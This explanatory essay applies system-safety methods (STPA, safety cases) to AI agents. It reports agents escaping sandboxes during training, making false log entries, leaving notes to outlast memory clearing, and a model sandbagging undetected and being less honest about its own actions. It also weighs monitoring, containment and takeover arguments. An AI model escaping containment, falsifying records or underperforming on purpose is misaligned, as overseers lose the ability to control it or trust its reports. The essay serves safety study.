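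Finally, the analysts look for reasons why someone might give an unsafe command. Real orders might be deleted, for example, after the engineer asks the agent to clear old orders out of the test database, which has the same layout as the live one. A week earlier, a colleague pointed a settings file at the live database while investigating a complaint and forgot to change it back. The agent finds the tables it expects and proposes to delete 40,000 orders. The approval prompt doesn't show which database the orders are in. The engineer was expecting a request like this and approves it, and the gateway lets it through because the agent's account has permission to delete. The real orders are deleted even though the agent followed its instructions and the engineer acted sensibly on what she knew.

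Several constraints follow from this scenario:

- The account that the agent uses for development must have no permission to change live data.
- Every approval prompt must name the database, and the gateway must supply the name, because the agent may have it wrong.
- The gateway must refuse any deletion in the live database until someone has made a backup and restored a copy from it.
- If the number of live orders drops sharply, the gateway must block the agent and alert someone other than the engineer.

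A good engineer could have written most of this list without STPA. For example, the first constraint requires separating the databases in advance, which Replit did only after an agent had deleted one. The table is more useful for cases that fewer people would think of, such as the harm from stopping the agent halfway. The table also depends entirely on the diagram, which doesn't show the route the agent would have if it found a colleague's password in an old file and logged in to the database directly.

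### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the most detailed published application. It examines a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent can read secret code and browse the web, and the company fears it will leak the code. Monitoring programs and a human auditor check the agent's work, and the company regularly clears the agent's memory.

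Mylius listed 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes. In one scenario, the agent stores notes in the company's files, so clearing its memory achieves nothing. In another, the developers in charge of the safeguards are slow to shut the agent down after it tries to leak code, because the company also wants its research to continue.

Both resemble what happened at OpenAI the following year, when agents left notes for one another on a shared server and staff allowed a test to continue after an alarm. That counts in the method's favour, but Mylius's tables contain so many entries that some were likely to match the next serious incident. He also worked from a published description, without access to a real company's systems, and didn't compare his results with what experts found using their ordinary methods. His claim that STPA finds causes which unstructured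 analysis may miss is therefore plausible but untested for AI. He recommends a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and count what they add. In a similar trial on ordinary software at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have caused at least four major incidents.

When Mylius wrote, AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and refers to ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation can follow that standard without using STPA or anything equally thorough.

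In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to produce rules that a computer can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with Bob, a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails Bob the reason. Reading the calendar, changing it and sending email are each harmless alone, but in combination they reveal her private medical information to Bob.

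Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from the losses. Emails must leave out private information unless the user agrees to include it, and everyone invited must hear about a change. They wrote these as rules about which data may reach which function, and in what order the agent must call the functions. A program outside the agent would check every call. It would block some, require others, allow the harmless ones and ask the user about the rest, so she would see a prompt only when a call carried some risk. They tested a mathematical model of this design with Alloy, a program that searches for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found ways to leak private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none among the sequences it searched once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

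The test did not involve a real agent, and the rules work only if every piece of data is labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow job because they think it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general one. This is even harder for a coding agent, because its shell can read, change and send data in a single command, so a label such as "can write" doesn't rule much out.

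Mylius expects language models to take over part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a program that uses a language model for this purpose. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with known errors still in it, and a doctored system description that steers the result. These are faults in the software around the model, which engineers can read and repair.

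### What a safety case for AI would have to show

To show that a system is safe enough, developers would need more than a list of hazards. They would need a safety case, like the one for the painkiller pump. In its safety case, the shop might claim that its agent, with its current permissions and model version, will destroy live orders less than once in ten years.

Developers can support such a claim by arguing that the AI can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out these arguments in 2024. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have since developed some of them in detail.

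In 2024, Arthur Goemans and others published a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent them, and shows that the model fails these tasks even with good software and expert prompting. The argument goes wrong if the list is incomplete, if the tests are harder than a real attack, or if the testers haven't brought out everything the model can do. It also stops working once models improve. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is incapable of a serious attack.

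In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the institute sketched an argument of the last kind to show that an AI research agent is honest. Its developers would train it through debates, in which copies of the AI argue with each other before a judge. They would have to show that the agent has become good at debating, that doing well in these debates means being honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that an occasional lie would be tolerable in its work. Buhl and colleagues presented the argument as a guide to research that remains to be done.

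That leaves safeguards, and few developers would rely on just one. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what people intend, and that the July attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It therefore uses several layers of protection.

How strong a case the layers make for safety depends on how independent they are. Suppose one run in 1,000 escapes from its sandbox and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, one run in 100,000 escapes unnoticed. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at appearing harmless to the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, one run in 2,000 escapes unnoticed, which is fifty times as many.

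Developers can't easily show that escapes are very rare just by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that escapes happen in fewer than one run in a million, they would need 3 million runs without an escape, about 21 times as many as Anthropic searched in July. They would also have to notice every escape and repeat the test for each new model.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that these can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

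The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines for training. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and stop a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. Automatic graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for its reasoning may learn to hide it. Copies of the model from earlier in the run should attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. Developers should keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, which would have prevented the false entries that OpenAI's agents made in July. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although most people meet the models after release.

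According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers who run the training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to write training data for another model.

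This is a good list, and several items would have helped in July, but most of it describes how careful people should be. Ladkin and Littlewood made the same complaint about IEC 61508. A safety case needs a claim that evidence could refute, such as that a skilled team with a month and the latest model couldn't reach the internet. It also needs a sceptical reader, but this list gives a veto only to people who work for the developer.

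In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines far better than current practice but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also treat any attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This would be an easy and useful addition, since aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses.

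By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its strongest evidence is for monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors, run on the records from July, raised an alarm about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox. A real escape in September is the better test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later. Monitoring takes about 20% more computing power for the models it covers, a modest increase for a safeguard of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

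### Three views of what the methods can do

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can be applied to highly capable AI. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argued in 2022 that people who work on AI safety had neglected decades of work on system safety. Following Leveson, he holds that safety arises from the technology together with the people and institutions around it, so developers can't make a system safe by working on the model alone. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, argued similarly in 2023 that developers can't assess a system's risks until they have said where and how people will use it. She had already put this into practice as first author of a 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Mylius cites both Dobbe and Khlaaf as earlier advocates of STPA for AI.

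Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it with methods they already have. These include least privilege, monitoring, audits and fail-safes, which put a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong.

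Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that safety engineering can be applied to highly capable AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say engineers make dangerous technology safe by understanding it and learning from failures. Developers grow AI models through training without understanding what results, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no second attempt after a failure with a system more capable than its makers.

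### Saying what must not happen

Nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should do, but Dobbe and Khlaaf can answer that STPA doesn't need one. The shop's analysts wrote down what must stay true of the orders, without ever describing good programming, and a gateway can check much of what they wrote. Least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, likewise requires only a list of what the task needs.

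This works well for losses that a short program can recognise. Deleted orders are easy to count, but it is much harder to write a rule against misleading a customer, or to label every phrase that might reveal an illness. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a capable system can find harmful plans that nobody thought to forbid. Even the navy's missile software, which chose missiles by a single fixed rule, did something like this. This argument is weaker against a gateway that allows only a few listed actions, but companies buy general agents to avoid writing such lists.

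### Software that people use for anything

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Dobbe and Khlaaf that safety isn't a property of a model. They point out that a model writing a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is advertising shoes from one who is stealing passwords, so some of the defence has to be elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter. If they are right, OpenAI could never make a single safety case for every use of Astra. Each hospital or bank would need its own, with help from OpenAI.

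The incidents of 2026 complicate this, because the harm came before anyone had put the models to ordinary use. OpenAI's agents left the closed environment in which they had been given a narrow assignment. System safety can cover such cases if analysts treat training and testing as uses too. Mylius drew the boundary of his system around the whole AI company for much the same reason. But analysts who know what a model is for still know little about what it might do while pursuing that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point here that the comparison with email misses.

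### Learning from failures

The space shuttle's programmers improved each version of the software by removing errors they had found in earlier ones. Retraining an AI model, however, can change anything in it, so a new version may lose improvements developers made in the last one. The Wall Street Journal, in a report Mowshowitz quotes, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra.

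OpenAI found this in tests and didn't release the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. They forecast slow adoption, which would give people years to learn from small accidents before AI controls anything vital. That forecast fits aviation better than programming, where companies gave agents broad authority within months.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports both sides. When staff began to use a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and gave some staff access again. Narayanan and Kapoor can call this ordinary engineering that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the tests missed the problem, and that OpenAI got to try again only because the model was too weak to stop the company. They compare advanced AI to a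 space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't repair after launch.

The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to much stronger ones. Every failure so far has been survivable, as both sides would have predicted for systems of this strength. If abilities grow in small steps and the failures at each step are visible, Karnofsky's cycle of running and correcting can continue. A system that behaved well while weak but differently once it had the means would break the cycle, and people couldn't predict the change from its good record.

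### A component that looks for a way round

Traditional hazard analysis assumes that a part, such as a valve, either works or fails. An agent that meets an obstacle may instead search for a way around it, which changes the control structure while the system is running. STPA can include such a route once someone has thought of it, as Mylius did with the notes in the files, but it can't guarantee that analysts have thought of every route.

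Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that computer security has always dealt with intelligent opponents, and that least privilege exists partly for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to computer security, but they find the comparison alarming. A defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one, and skilled people regularly break into systems that other skilled people built.

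OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually attack its containment. This is sensible because the attacks can find escape routes that no analyst would anticipate. A clean result shows only that these models didn't escape. It is weaker evidence about their successors, and weaker still if a model can deliberately perform badly. Astra has done so undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to.

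In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accepted part of the pessimists' argument. They wrote that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want common limits on capability, which companies could exceed only after proving that their safeguards are adequate. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI finds harder as they become more capable. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more capable systems because they don't believe anyone can currently prove that such safeguards are adequate.
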